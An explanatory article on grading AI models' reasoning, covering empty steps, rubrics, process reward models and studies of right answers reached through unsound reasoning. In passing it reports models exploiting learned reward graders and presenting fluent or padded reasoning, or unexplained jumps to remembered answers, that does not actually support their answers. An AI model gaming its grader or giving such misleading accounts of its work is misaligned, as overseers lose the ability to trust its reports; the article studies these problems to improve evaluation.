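# Grading an AI model's reasoning as well as its answer: rubrics that detect empty steps

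## What is an empty reasoning step?

An *empty step* is a part of an AI model's argument that has the form of reasoning but adds no claim, calculation or inference that supports the answer. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, often give an argument along with their answer, with a claim, some evidence, a check and a conclusion. People who test or train these models can grade the answer alone or the argument as well. Grading only the answer cannot detect an empty step, and grading only whether each expected part of the argument is present may even reward it.

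### Where the written steps come from

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. The model can therefore use its own earlier text as scratch paper. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can write down a partial result, use it in later computation, and take more steps on a hard question than on an easy one. A single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot add steps for a harder question.

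Developers now train models to reason at length before they reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model without the extra reasoning gives the wrong answer, "sugar cube", then explains line by line how a white cube could count as dark. A model that reasons first considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the bean.

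The *private reasoning*, also called the chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its reply. The *visible solution* is the explanation it then gives the user. There may also be a separate summary of the private reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a different model writes this summary, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and recent Claude models omit the summary unless a developer asks for it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers pay for the hidden reasoning and can request a summary. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary is a few bare lines of division ending at 21, while the visible solution has a heading and a sentence about the method. Someone outside the company who wants to grade the reasoning can usually see only the visible solution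 and, at best, a paraphrase of the private reasoning.

### Grading answers and grading steps

*Outcome grading* scores a response only by whether its final answer is right. It takes little effort, and its results are hard to dispute when there is an answer key. *Process grading* scores the steps a response gives to support its answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue for process grading because counting a model's right answers does little to show how it reached any of them.

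A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a grader scores a response. The usual reason for using one is that many language tasks have no single answer that a program could check (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026). The score is often the sum of the points for the criteria that the response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives every medical or scientific question its own rubric of 7 to 20 items, each labeled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A response meets a *presence criterion* by containing something, such as a section on alternative explanations, and an *absence criterion* by avoiding something, such as a false claim or an unsupported jump.

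A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader. Much of its appeal is its low cost. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model judge scored responses on seven or eight yes-or-no criteria per prompt throughout a small training run, for about $12 in total. A *process reward model* is a more specialised grader. Developers usually build one by training a language model to output a number for each step of a solution (Lee and Hockenmaier, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, 2025).

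Developers can use such scores in *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for some outputs and penalises it for others, so that the rewarded kind becomes more common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a Chinese reasoning model, describes an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned from two equally weighted rewards. One was for a correct result, and the other was for enclosing the reasoning in a pair of tags. Neither depended on the content of the reasoning, so a page of platitudes between the tags would have earned the full reward if the final answer was correct. The developers kept the rewards simple because they had seen models in large training runs learn to exploit more elaborate graders that were themselves trained.

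### One question, three responses

A chain has 40 shops. Ten of them adopted a new stock system, and last quarter those ten sold 12% more per shop than the other 30. In the previous quarter, before they had the system, the same ten were already selling 11% more. Should the chain buy the system for every shop?

Nearly all of the 12% lead existed before the system was introduced, because the ten shops were already 11% ahead. If the average of the other shops is set at 100 in each quarter, the ten stood at 111 before and 112 after. Their lead grew by one percentage point, and their level relative to the other shops rose by about 0.9% (112 ÷ 111 ≈ 1.009). Reasoning tests often include flaws like this. Nwadike and colleagues reproduce a question in which a preschool programme seems to improve children's later success at school. The correct reply is that many of the children had previously received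 some other education, which the investigators did not know.

Suppose the chain puts its question to a model and requires five parts: claim, evidence, alternative explanations, check, conclusion. Here are three possible responses.

> **A.** *Claim:* The sales figures do not show that the system is worth buying. *Evidence:* The ten shops are 12% ahead now, but they were 11% ahead before they had it. *Alternative explanations:* Whatever put them ahead then, such as a better location, may still be keeping them ahead. *Check:* 12 − 11 = 1, so the lead has grown by only one percentage point since. *Conclusion:* This evidence does not justify buying the system.

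> **B.** *Claim:* This is an important decision, and a sound answer must rest on a careful reading of the available information. *Evidence:* The data offer valuable insight into the question and deserve close attention in context. *Alternative explanations:* Other factors may also have influenced the outcome, and each must be weighed before drawing any firm conclusion. *Check:* I have reviewed every step above and confirm that the reasoning is consistent, balanced and in line with all the information. *Conclusion:* The answer is no on this evidence.

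> **C.** *Claim:* The figures are not good evidence for the system. *Evidence:* The ten shops were already 11% ahead before they had it, and they are 12% ahead now. *Alternative explanations:* The shops that adopted it may have been stronger all along. *Check:* 12 − 11 = 2, so the lead has grown by two points, which is still small. *Conclusion:* On this evidence, the answer is no.

The conclusion is the same each time, and it is a sound one, so outcome grading cannot separate the three.

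### What makes B empty

Each field of B contains roughly the expected kind of sentence, but the first four would fit equally well in an answer about a bridge or a vaccine. More importantly, they would fit equally well before the opposite answer, "Yes, buy it." A step that supports one answer should make the opposite answer harder to give, and nothing in B does. B is an example of *template-filling*, which means completing the expected parts of an argument with empty steps.

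Asking whether a sentence would fit any other problem is a good first test, but a rough one, because whether a sentence is empty depends partly on what the rest of the response does with it. "We must weigh the 12% figure carefully against the 11% figure" fits no other problem and is still empty, because the response never does the weighing. A sentence that repeats figures from the question can also be a real step. A's evidence consists of two such figures, and it counts because the model picked out the earlier quarter to compare with the later one, then used both figures in the subtraction.

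B's line about other factors is harder to classify. It is true and points toward the right explanation, since something other than the system probably explains most of the lead. But it names no factor and uses no figure, so a generous reader has to supply the reasoning. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a close relative of the empty step called empty rhetoric, which is fluent and superficially persuasive text without substance. The paper distinguishes it from weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and from unverified claims. "The system has paid off at other chains" would be an unverified claim because it has content and lacks only support. B's line falls somewhere between empty rhetoric and weasel words. Prompting the models in the study, most of them from 2024, to reason step by step produced more empty rhetoric.

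When Liang and colleagues asked human raters to spot empty rhetoric and similar flaws, agreement was barely above chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports much higher agreement on a narrower question. After a short training session, 21 graduate students used a coding guide to mark each step of a model's programming plan as essential or non-essential, and the averaged scores of three raters had a reliability of 0.93. The two statistics are not directly comparable, since averaging raters' scores raises reliability and padding is probably easier to see in a programming plan than in advice. Still, asking raters about one step at a time and giving them examples seems to help a lot.

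Length is a poor guide to whether reasoning is empty. B has about ninety words and A about sixty-five, and one sentence, "They were already 11% ahead before they had the system", would make most of A's argument by itself. OpenAI's documentation contains an unintentional example. When asked for the capital of France, the model answers in six words, but the summary of its reasoning uses about seventy words on Paris's charm and the wish to be brief. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* reports that on hard programming tasks, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged about 14 steps when it succeeded and 8 when it failed, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to succeed with fewer steps. On the easier tasks, the number of steps had almost no relation to success.

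### Wrong, missing, redundant, circular, decorative

A step can fail in other ways, and graders need to know which failure they are looking at.

| Kind of step | What is amiss | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Adds nothing that supports the answer | "It is essential to weigh every factor." |
| Wrong | Contains a falsehood or a faulty inference | "12 − 11 = 2." |
| Missing | The argument needs it and nobody wrote it | "The ten shops are 12% ahead, so not on this evidence." |
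| Redundant | Repeats content the response already has | "To repeat, they were 11% ahead before." |
| Circular | Uses the conclusion as its own support | "The figures do not justify buying, because buying would need better figures." |
| Decorative | Has little or no effect on the model's answer, whatever its content | Possibly any sentence, including A's subtraction |

Unlike an empty step, C's wrong step contributes to the argument, but it contains an error. Changing the 2 to a 1 makes C essentially the same argument as A. B can't be repaired this way because it has no error, so a grader who looks only for mistakes will find nothing wrong with it. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish four criteria for judging a step: whether it agrees with the information in the question (groundedness), whether it follows from earlier steps or at least does not contradict them (validity), whether its preconditions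 are in place (coherence), and whether it helps to reach the right answer (utility). C's subtraction fails on validity. B's platitudes contradict nothing and presuppose nothing, so on a lenient reading they pass every criterion except utility.

Missing and empty steps often occur together. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, created solutions with missing reasoning by deleting an essential step from correct mathematical solutions. B also lacks its essential step, the comparison between the two quarters. A careful reader may notice the gap that a deletion leaves, but in B another sentence fills that gap.

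The literature defines redundancy more loosely. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as redundant if removing it does not affect the correctness of the solution, which makes every empty step redundant. A stricter definition is worth using. In one plan from the programming study, a model worked out how to generate random strings until one matched a pattern, then summarised the structure and listed the required imports again. The repetition was wasteful, but removing it would leave the work intact in the earlier steps. In B, by contrast, removing the empty steps leaves only the conclusion.

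Circular reasoning is the fault most similar to an empty step, and Sun and colleagues put the two in one category. They had a language model write solutions that were tautological, logically empty or purely assertive, yet ended in the right answer. In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution derives the answer, 20 trucks, from a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", which does not exist. Despite the grand phrasing, one sentence is arguably not empty: it says that 20 is the number which, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60. This is true and checks the answer, though it gives no way of finding it.

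Unlike the other labels, *decorative* describes the model more than the text. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a step decorative when it has minimal causal effect on the model's answer, which they estimate by changing numbers in the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In their example, the model wrote a correct self-check but did not use it, and gave a wrong answer. A's subtraction could also be decorative, if the model's answer was in effect already "no" before it wrote the step, but it would still be a good reason for the chain to keep its money. A reader can judge whether a step is empty from the visible solution alone, but finding out whether it is decorative requires an experiment on the model.

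## How often does a right answer rest on unsound reasoning?

Published estimates of how often a right answer rests on unsound reasoning range from about 1% to 100%. They vary mostly because the problems differed in difficulty and researchers counted different things as unsound. Researchers often call these answers false positives. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines a false positive as a correct final answer reached by an incorrect or flawed path. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and physics, where answer keys exist and experts can agree, at least roughly, on where an argument goes wrong.

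### Being right without a reason

A model may simply recall the answer. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark for checking a model's reasoning step by step against a text that comes with the question. In some of its cases, the model ignored the text and was right because a fact it recalled happened to match the answer key. Of the responses with at least one step unfaithful to the text, 49.5% still ended in the right answer.

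A model may also guess, and some questions make that easy. *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) turned proof exercises from a competition handbook into questions with checkable answers. For example, "Prove that x² + y² + z² = 2xyz has no positive integer solutions" became a request to find all the positive integer solutions, to which "there are none" is an obvious guess. Always giving the most common answer of each type (number, expression, yes or no, list) would have scored 33% on the 270 problems, more than GPT-3.5's 28.5%.

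Trying a few cases is a more defensible kind of guessing. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is asked to find every function f satisfying f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). The model tests some simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and stops. The answer is right, but the model skips the hard part, which is showing that no other function works.

Finally, an error may be harmless. Response C in the shop example gets a subtraction wrong, but one-point and two-point increases in the lead are about equally poor reasons to buy the system.

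Unsound reasoning can account for a larger share of a model's right answers when the problems are hard. Suppose a model has a sound argument for a share *s* of the problems and gets all of those right, and that it still reaches the right answer on each of the rest with probability *g*. The unsound share of its right answers is then (1 − s)g ÷ (s + (1 − s)g). If *g* is one in five, that share is about 2% when the model can soundly solve 90% of the problems and 44% when it can solve only 20%. The share rises because the model has fewer sound solutions, since *g* is the same in both cases.

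### Six kinds of flawed success

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed catalogue of right answers reached through unsound reasoning. The team trained a small, four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 with rewards only for right final answers. The model then answered 170 problems from four standard mathematics tests four times each, for a total of 680 responses. From these responses, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways bad reasoning had led to a right answer. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then reviewed the responses themselves, excluded five problems they could not judge, and sorted the right answers with flawed reasoning into six categories.

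| Category | What the model does | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected Operational Preconditions | Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0, though x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical Coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for numerator plus denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
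| Inductive Overgeneralization | Infers a general rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Jumps to the right expression from steps that do not lead there | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unverified Assumptions | Assumes something unproved that turns out to hold | Takes a triangle to be equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
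| Outcome Irrelevance | Makes an error that does not reach the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts add up to 131. In a separate check on the same model, Yuan and colleagues report that human annotators judged 152 of 403 right answers unsound, or 38%. The two totals differ, but by either count, about a third or more of this model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning. How serious the flaw is depends on the category. Many teachers would take off a mark for failing to check that x is not zero and accept the rest. Solutions in the Numerical Coincidence and Miracle Steps categories, which make up a third of the 131, usually contain no argument that could be repaired.

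One problem in the study takes a point through six rounds of three operations: reflect it in the horizontal axis, move it up by 2, and reflect it in the vertical axis. The point ends at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model tried to undo all six rounds but counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid only two and answered (−7, −1). This is correct because two rounds return any point to where it was, so any even number of rounds does too. This fact does not appear in the model's solution. With seven rounds, the same method would have given (7, −1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

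Miracle Steps are the category closest to empty steps, since the text before the jump contributes nothing to the answer. In one example, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed. Then, under the heading "Try a different approach", it wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, confirmed that the equation holds for n = 1, and said there were no other solutions.

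To see whether the model had access to answers like the correct pair in advance, the team made it give only a final answer, with no working, and collected its 64 most probable candidates. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, and for 63% of those where the model had reached the right answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning.

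This fits the idea that the model remembers an answer and jumps to it when its derivation fails, but it is only a correlation. An answer can be among 64 candidates without having influenced the written solution. For one contest problem with the answer 809, the candidates also included 807, 808 and 810, which looks at least as much like estimation as like memory. The model may also tend to jump on problems whose answers it can quickly approximate, whether or not it saw them in training. Yuan and colleagues also call the link correlational, but they think memorisation is a likely contributor, because the harder tests have a wide range of possible answers and the model rarely solves their problems even with full reasoning. There are only about 20 Miracle Steps cases, so a gap of 20 percentage points is roughly four cases. A stronger test would be to change the numbers in each problem so that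 the remembered answer is wrong, and see whether the jumps go away.

### Stronger models and stricter marking

The same team tested whether the leading models of 2025 did this too, using 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound argument. Each leading model answered each problem once, and human annotators judged the results. Of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 4 rested on unsound reasoning. The figure was 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

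The team chose problems where bad reasoning is known to lead to the right answer, so these are not general rates. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators had trouble following them. Still, every model missed some of the possible orders in a geometry problem that places four points on a line without giving their order. In another problem, about a triangle of numbers, Gemini and Claude found that a quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1 and concluded, without proof, that the pattern repeats.

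Other studies compare the two scores on problems not chosen for this purpose. For *CHAMP*, Mao and colleagues marked the first wrong step in each of 540 solutions by hand. Mahdavi and colleagues had seven evaluators, all former national olympiad medallists or people with doctoral-level training, judge five models on 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues used 146 competition problems with a final answer, and three experts in turn reviewed every judgement. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) covers eight models and 50 problems. The table gives some results as rounded percentages.

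| Study | Model | Right final answer | Right answer and sound solution | Sound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 57 | 22 | 40 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o3-mini | 48 | 7 | 14 |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* | Eight models together | 53 | 48 | 90 |

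The olympiad rates are very low, but they cover only the shortlist problems that have a definite final answer, and may rest on very few solutions. The two best rates in the study, 12.5% for OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% for o3-mini, could be just one solution in eight and one in seven. Guo and colleagues do give counts, and they also found that sound reasoning was rare on olympiad problems. None of their 13 right answers to these problems had sound reasoning, while a little over half did on two easier sources of problems. (Their introduction gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions in one of these sources, a set of training data, but their results table gives it as the share of right answers with sound reasoning.) In the last study in the table, 21 of 211 right answers had a wrong solution. Some of those came from questions that begin "Is it possible to…", where a model can correctly say no for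 a bad reason.

Part of the gap between the rate of correct answers and the rate of sound solutions comes from the length of the solutions. Guo and colleagues pass a solution only if every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. If each step of a 30-step solution independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the solution passes only about 55% of the time, even if the model never guesses. A low pass rate therefore shows that many solutions contain at least one unsound step, which is a weaker finding than that their answers had no support.

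### Measurements on current models

The 2025 figures come from models that are now old, and they are no guide to what a model can prove today. AI models have since proved major theorems, in some cases with proofs that a computer has checked line by line. Ordinary test scores have risen too. On the 100 questions of *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right in 52% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 91. The more recent studies of reasoning cover models from the first half of 2026, and their results conflict.

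Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in most of the 237 solutions, AI models did the same for all of them, and the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 right answers, 24 contained an error. In 22 of those, the error did not invalidate the argument because the model corrected it, dropped that line of thought, made it in a side remark, or reached an answer that did not depend on it. The other two right answers, a little over 1% of the 154, had no valid argument. One of these two questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The AI model argued that an amplitude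 goes down and answered "down", which was correct only because the frequency also goes down.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They looked for shortcuts, meaning solutions that search, guess or extrapolate at the very step the question was meant to test. A panel of three AI judges found shortcuts behind 21% of GPT-5.5's right answers. Across eleven models, the rate ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44% for GPT-4.1, a much older model included for comparison. The judges flagged more solutions on harder problems, from 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems to 28.3% for contest problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam.

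Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had found in a sample of solutions. But the judges also flagged 17% of the solutions that the experts had passed. With those error rates, they would flag about 21% of solutions even if only 9% contained shortcuts. The false alarms must be rarer on easy problems, where the judges flagged almost nothing, and nobody knows how they vary from model to model. Calling the rates lower bounds therefore seems too strong, at least for the better models.

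The paper's definition of a shortcut also covers some sound reasoning. One of its main examples is a request for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the search replaces a derivation from number theory. The search may well avoid the skill that the question was meant to test, but the argument is sound. A number has only one prime factorisation, so once the product matches, no other answer is possible.

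Yeadon and colleagues, by contrast, may undercount unsound reasoning, because they do not treat an omitted proof or an unsupported but plausible claim as an error. Response B in the shop example would probably pass their check. The two studies together suggest that current models seldom reach a right answer through a plainly false argument. Models seem to leave out the hard part more often, but nobody has a good estimate of how often.

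### When the answer is enough

The six primes also show an advantage of outcome grading. Someone who checks only the answer gives full marks whether it came from the search, the elegant derivation or a method that nobody has thought of yet. Process graders can come to favor the method they expected.

Outcome grading is also more objective. When Yeadon and colleagues compared their human labels with the AI ones, the two agreed on whether the final answer was right for 95.6% of solutions, and on whether the solution contained an error for 79.3%. Where both sets of labels included a first false step, it was the same step only 51.4% of the time. Outcome grading is cheaper too, because a program can compare an answer with a key almost for free, while a serious judgement of an olympiad solution needs a mathematician, and preferably a second one to check the first.

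An answer key can catch bad reasoning that a reader would miss. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading detail to problems from a graduate economics exam. The models went wrong more often, but they still wrote complete and coherent derivations and, if anything, rated the altered problems as easier. Because the responses showed no sign of the error, the paper recommends checking them against a verified answer or an independent solver.

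Answer keys also contain errors. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16 with a wrong or physically defective reference answer. A question like the shop chain's usually has no key when someone asks it.

Final answers are often enough to rank models, but they are less reliable when scores are close. Mao and colleagues checked the full solutions of four models, which ranked in the same order on solutions as on answers. In the results of Ren and colleagues, GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 48.1% to 46.9% on right answers, but trails it by 38.0% to 41.7% when shortcuts don't count. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two small open models that had tied at 63.6% on a mathematics test. An AI judge scored the reasoning in the responses each model was most confident about, and gave one model 94 out of 100 and the other 77.5.

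Often the user only wants a right answer. A person who needs those six primes can multiply them together to check the answer, and doesn't need to know how the model found them. The same is true of any one-off question where someone can check the answer or a trusted key exists.

Grading only the answer stops being enough when people take success on past questions as a sign that the model will get new ones right. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models got questions with a missing fact that they could have looked up. Each question had two versions of the hidden fact, one that made the likely answer right and one that made it wrong. In 21 of 64 cases the model answered without looking, and eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. The visible information was the same in both versions, so an outcome grader would have given full marks to about half of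 the cases even though the model made the same mistake in all of them. When a separate program made the model look up the missing fact in those 21 cases, all 64 answers came out right.

Some decisions also need reasons that others can examine. If the managers of the ten shops object to losing their new system, head office can show them response A, which compares the two quarters. Response B would give them no reasoning to dispute. People also reuse reasoning in later decisions. Suppose the chain later finds that the system pays for itself if it widens the lead by at least 1.5 points. Anyone who relies on A's subtraction will still decide against the system, but anyone who copies C's will buy it for all 40 shops.

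## Why can a step be correct and still contribute nothing?

A step is correct if it contains no error, but it contributes only if it brings the argument closer to its answer. Response B's platitudes are correct but contribute nothing, and the main scoring methods differ greatly in how they treat such steps.

### Scoring steps for errors

Large-scale step grading began at OpenAI with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 math solutions written by a model based on GPT-4, then trained a process reward model to predict the labels.

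Labelers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution, and every other step was negative. So the labels recorded, at least roughly, which steps were empty. But when Lightman and colleagues scored solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive and multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct.

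This hardly mattered for their purpose, because a padded solution with the right answer still counted as right. They used the scores to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the picks were right 78.2% of the time with neutral steps counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral steps counted as negative. The difference was more visible in an early phase of the labeling, when labelers extended a solution one step at a time from a set of candidates. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

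This kind of score can even be higher for empty steps. Suppose a process reward model gives each of B's first four parts a 0.98 chance of being correct, and each of A's a 0.95 chance. B then scores 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92 and A scores 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that B would score higher, because a sentence with less content has less that could be wrong.

Newer process reward models are better at finding errors. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes out its check of each step before giving a verdict. This model outperformed a conventional process reward model while training on roughly a hundredth of the labels. But it still marks each step only as "correct" or "incorrect", so even a flawless version would pass B's platitudes.

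### A separate score for redundancy

One remedy is to keep the neutral label. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ReasonEval, a grader trained on the OpenAI labels. It gives each step a probability of being positive, neutral or negative. A step's *validity* is the sum of its positive and neutral probabilities, and its *redundancy* is the neutral probability alone. If one of B's platitudes were scored 5% positive, 93% neutral and 2% negative, it would have a validity of 0.98 and a redundancy of 0.93. A whole solution gets the lowest validity and the highest redundancy found among its steps. Redundancy here covers both empty steps and steps that repeat earlier content.

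ReasonEval was much better at finding errors than at finding redundancy. Xia and colleagues tested several versions on 159 solutions with and without errors, all with correct final answers, and on 300 solutions with and without redundant steps. They report the area under the curve, the probability that a grader rates a randomly chosen flawed solution as worse than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 50%. The best version reached 90.8% for errors, but no version exceeded 65.6% for redundancy. A process reward model trained only on the labels "correct" and "incorrect" scored 54.5% for redundancy, barely better than guessing. Versions built on models that were better at mathematics tended to find more errors but were no better at finding redundant steps.

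Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguity, since people can disagree about what counts as progress. The grader also scores each step without access to later ones, which probably widens the gap, because a calculation that looks pointless on line 3 may be essential on line 9.

### Measuring how far a step moves the answer

Another approach does without labels. A language model can estimate how probable an answer is, given the question and the steps so far. Adding one more step and repeating the estimate gives a measure of how informative that step is:

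> gain = log₂ (probability of the answer after the step ÷ probability before it)

The unit is the bit, and one bit means the probability has doubled. Suppose the measuring model gives "no" a probability of 0.20 in the shop example. B's line about other factors raises it to 0.21, and A's comparison of the two quarters then raises it to 0.70.

| Step | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Other factors may also have influenced the outcome." | 0.20 | 0.21 | log₂ 1.05 ≈ 0.07 bits |
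| "They were 11% ahead before and are 12% ahead now, so the lead grew by one point." | 0.21 | 0.70 | log₂ 3.33 ≈ 1.74 bits |

Gains add up, so the two steps together contribute 1.81 bits, the same as moving directly from 0.20 to 0.70. Any number of further platitudes that left the probability at 0.70 would add nothing to the total.

The formula follows a measure that Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ReCEval*. They trained language models to predict the answer with and without each step, and scored a chain of reasoning by its least informative step. To test the measure, they added useless steps to human-written arguments about school science. The score's correlation with the presence of an irrelevant sentence was 0.67 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.54 for the best earlier method. For word-for-word repetition, methods that compare sentences did better, with a correlation of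 0.83 compared with 0.66 for ReCEval.

Good arguments do not always gain at every step. Only 72.7% of the unaltered human arguments did, along with 35% to 39% of the arguments with planted useless steps. A rule requiring a gain at every step would therefore reject more than a quarter of the good arguments and accept more than a third of the padded ones. Prasad and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which requires a gain only over each run of three steps. It accepts 92.0% of the good arguments, but also 81% to 83% of the padded ones, because useless steps can pass as easily as slow ones.

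### Where the gain formula fails

A step can gain a lot by stating the answer. If a response opens with "The answer is no", the probability of "no" might jump from 0.20 to 0.98. That is a gain of 2.29 bits, more than the whole argument in the table, and it leaves at most 0.03 bits for all later steps combined. Circular steps benefit in the same way. A grader could delete any sentence that states the answer before measuring, but it might miss a paraphrase.

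The credit a step gets for ruling out a wrong answer depends on how much probability the measuring model had given that answer. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.20. If the step eliminates a wrong answer that had a probability of 0.60, the right answer rises to 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50, a gain of 1.32 bits. If the wrong answer had a probability of only 0.10, the gain is 0.15 bits.

Some steps are useful only once a later step builds on them. "The ten shops are 12% ahead now" sounds like a reason to buy the system, so on its own it might lower the probability of "no" from 0.40 to 0.25, a loss of 0.68 bits. "They were 11% ahead before" might then raise it to 0.90, a gain of 1.85 bits. The comparison needs both facts, but the formula penalises the first and gives all the credit to the second. It also undervalues definitions. "Let x be the numerator" barely changes any probability, but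 the algebra can't start without it.

Prasad and colleagues measure gain towards the answer that the argument itself reaches, so a false step towards a wrong answer can score very well. They therefore score correctness separately. The formula also measures a step's effect on the measuring model, which does not establish whether the step affected the model that wrote it.

### Scoring progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score a step by how much it changes the chance of finishing with the right answer. In principle, a model completes the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and the score is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. With the same probabilities as before, the platitude would earn 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01 and the comparison would earn 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49.

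Using a difference instead of a ratio matters most when the chances are low. A step that raises the chance from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 3.3 bits under the gain formula but less than one percentage point of progress. Measuring progress also requires an answer key to identify which completions succeeded.

The model that completes the solutions, which Setlur and colleagues call the prover, should be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong prover succeeds from any point in the solution and a very weak one fails from any point, so in both cases no step appears to help. If the prover gets *K* attempts, each with success rate *q*, and counts as successful when any of them is right, its chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose a good step raises *q* from 0.10 to 0.30. With four attempts, the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the step scores 0.42. With 32 attempts, it rises from 0.97 to almost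 1, so the same step scores only 0.03. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with search, four attempts worked best, and for the largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, a weaker 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than the model itself.

The method also worked in training. Setlur and colleagues trained two small Google models with a reward that combined progress and the outcome, and accuracy was more than 7% higher than with a reward model that scored only the outcome. The smaller model needed about a sixth as much training data to reach the same accuracy.

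Running all those completions takes a lot of compute, so in practice a trained model predicts the progress, and its errors limit the method. VinePPO, covered in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), runs actual completions instead, using the model being trained as its own prover. Setlur and colleagues argue that this loses the main benefit, because when a model is its own prover, rewarding progress leads to the same updates as rewarding the outcome alone.

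Progress is also deliberately a different measure from correctness. Setlur and colleagues point out that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Response C's "12 − 11 = 2" would probably earn as much credit as A's correct subtraction, because both lead to "no". That is reasonable if the goal is more correct answers, but it doesn't suit the shop chain, which may reuse the result of the subtraction.

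### What models learn from step scores

The weaknesses of step scores become much more serious when a model trains on them. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small Alibaba model on a reward for a correct final answer combined with the sum of a process reward model's scores. It ended up less accurate than the same model trained on the answer reward alone.

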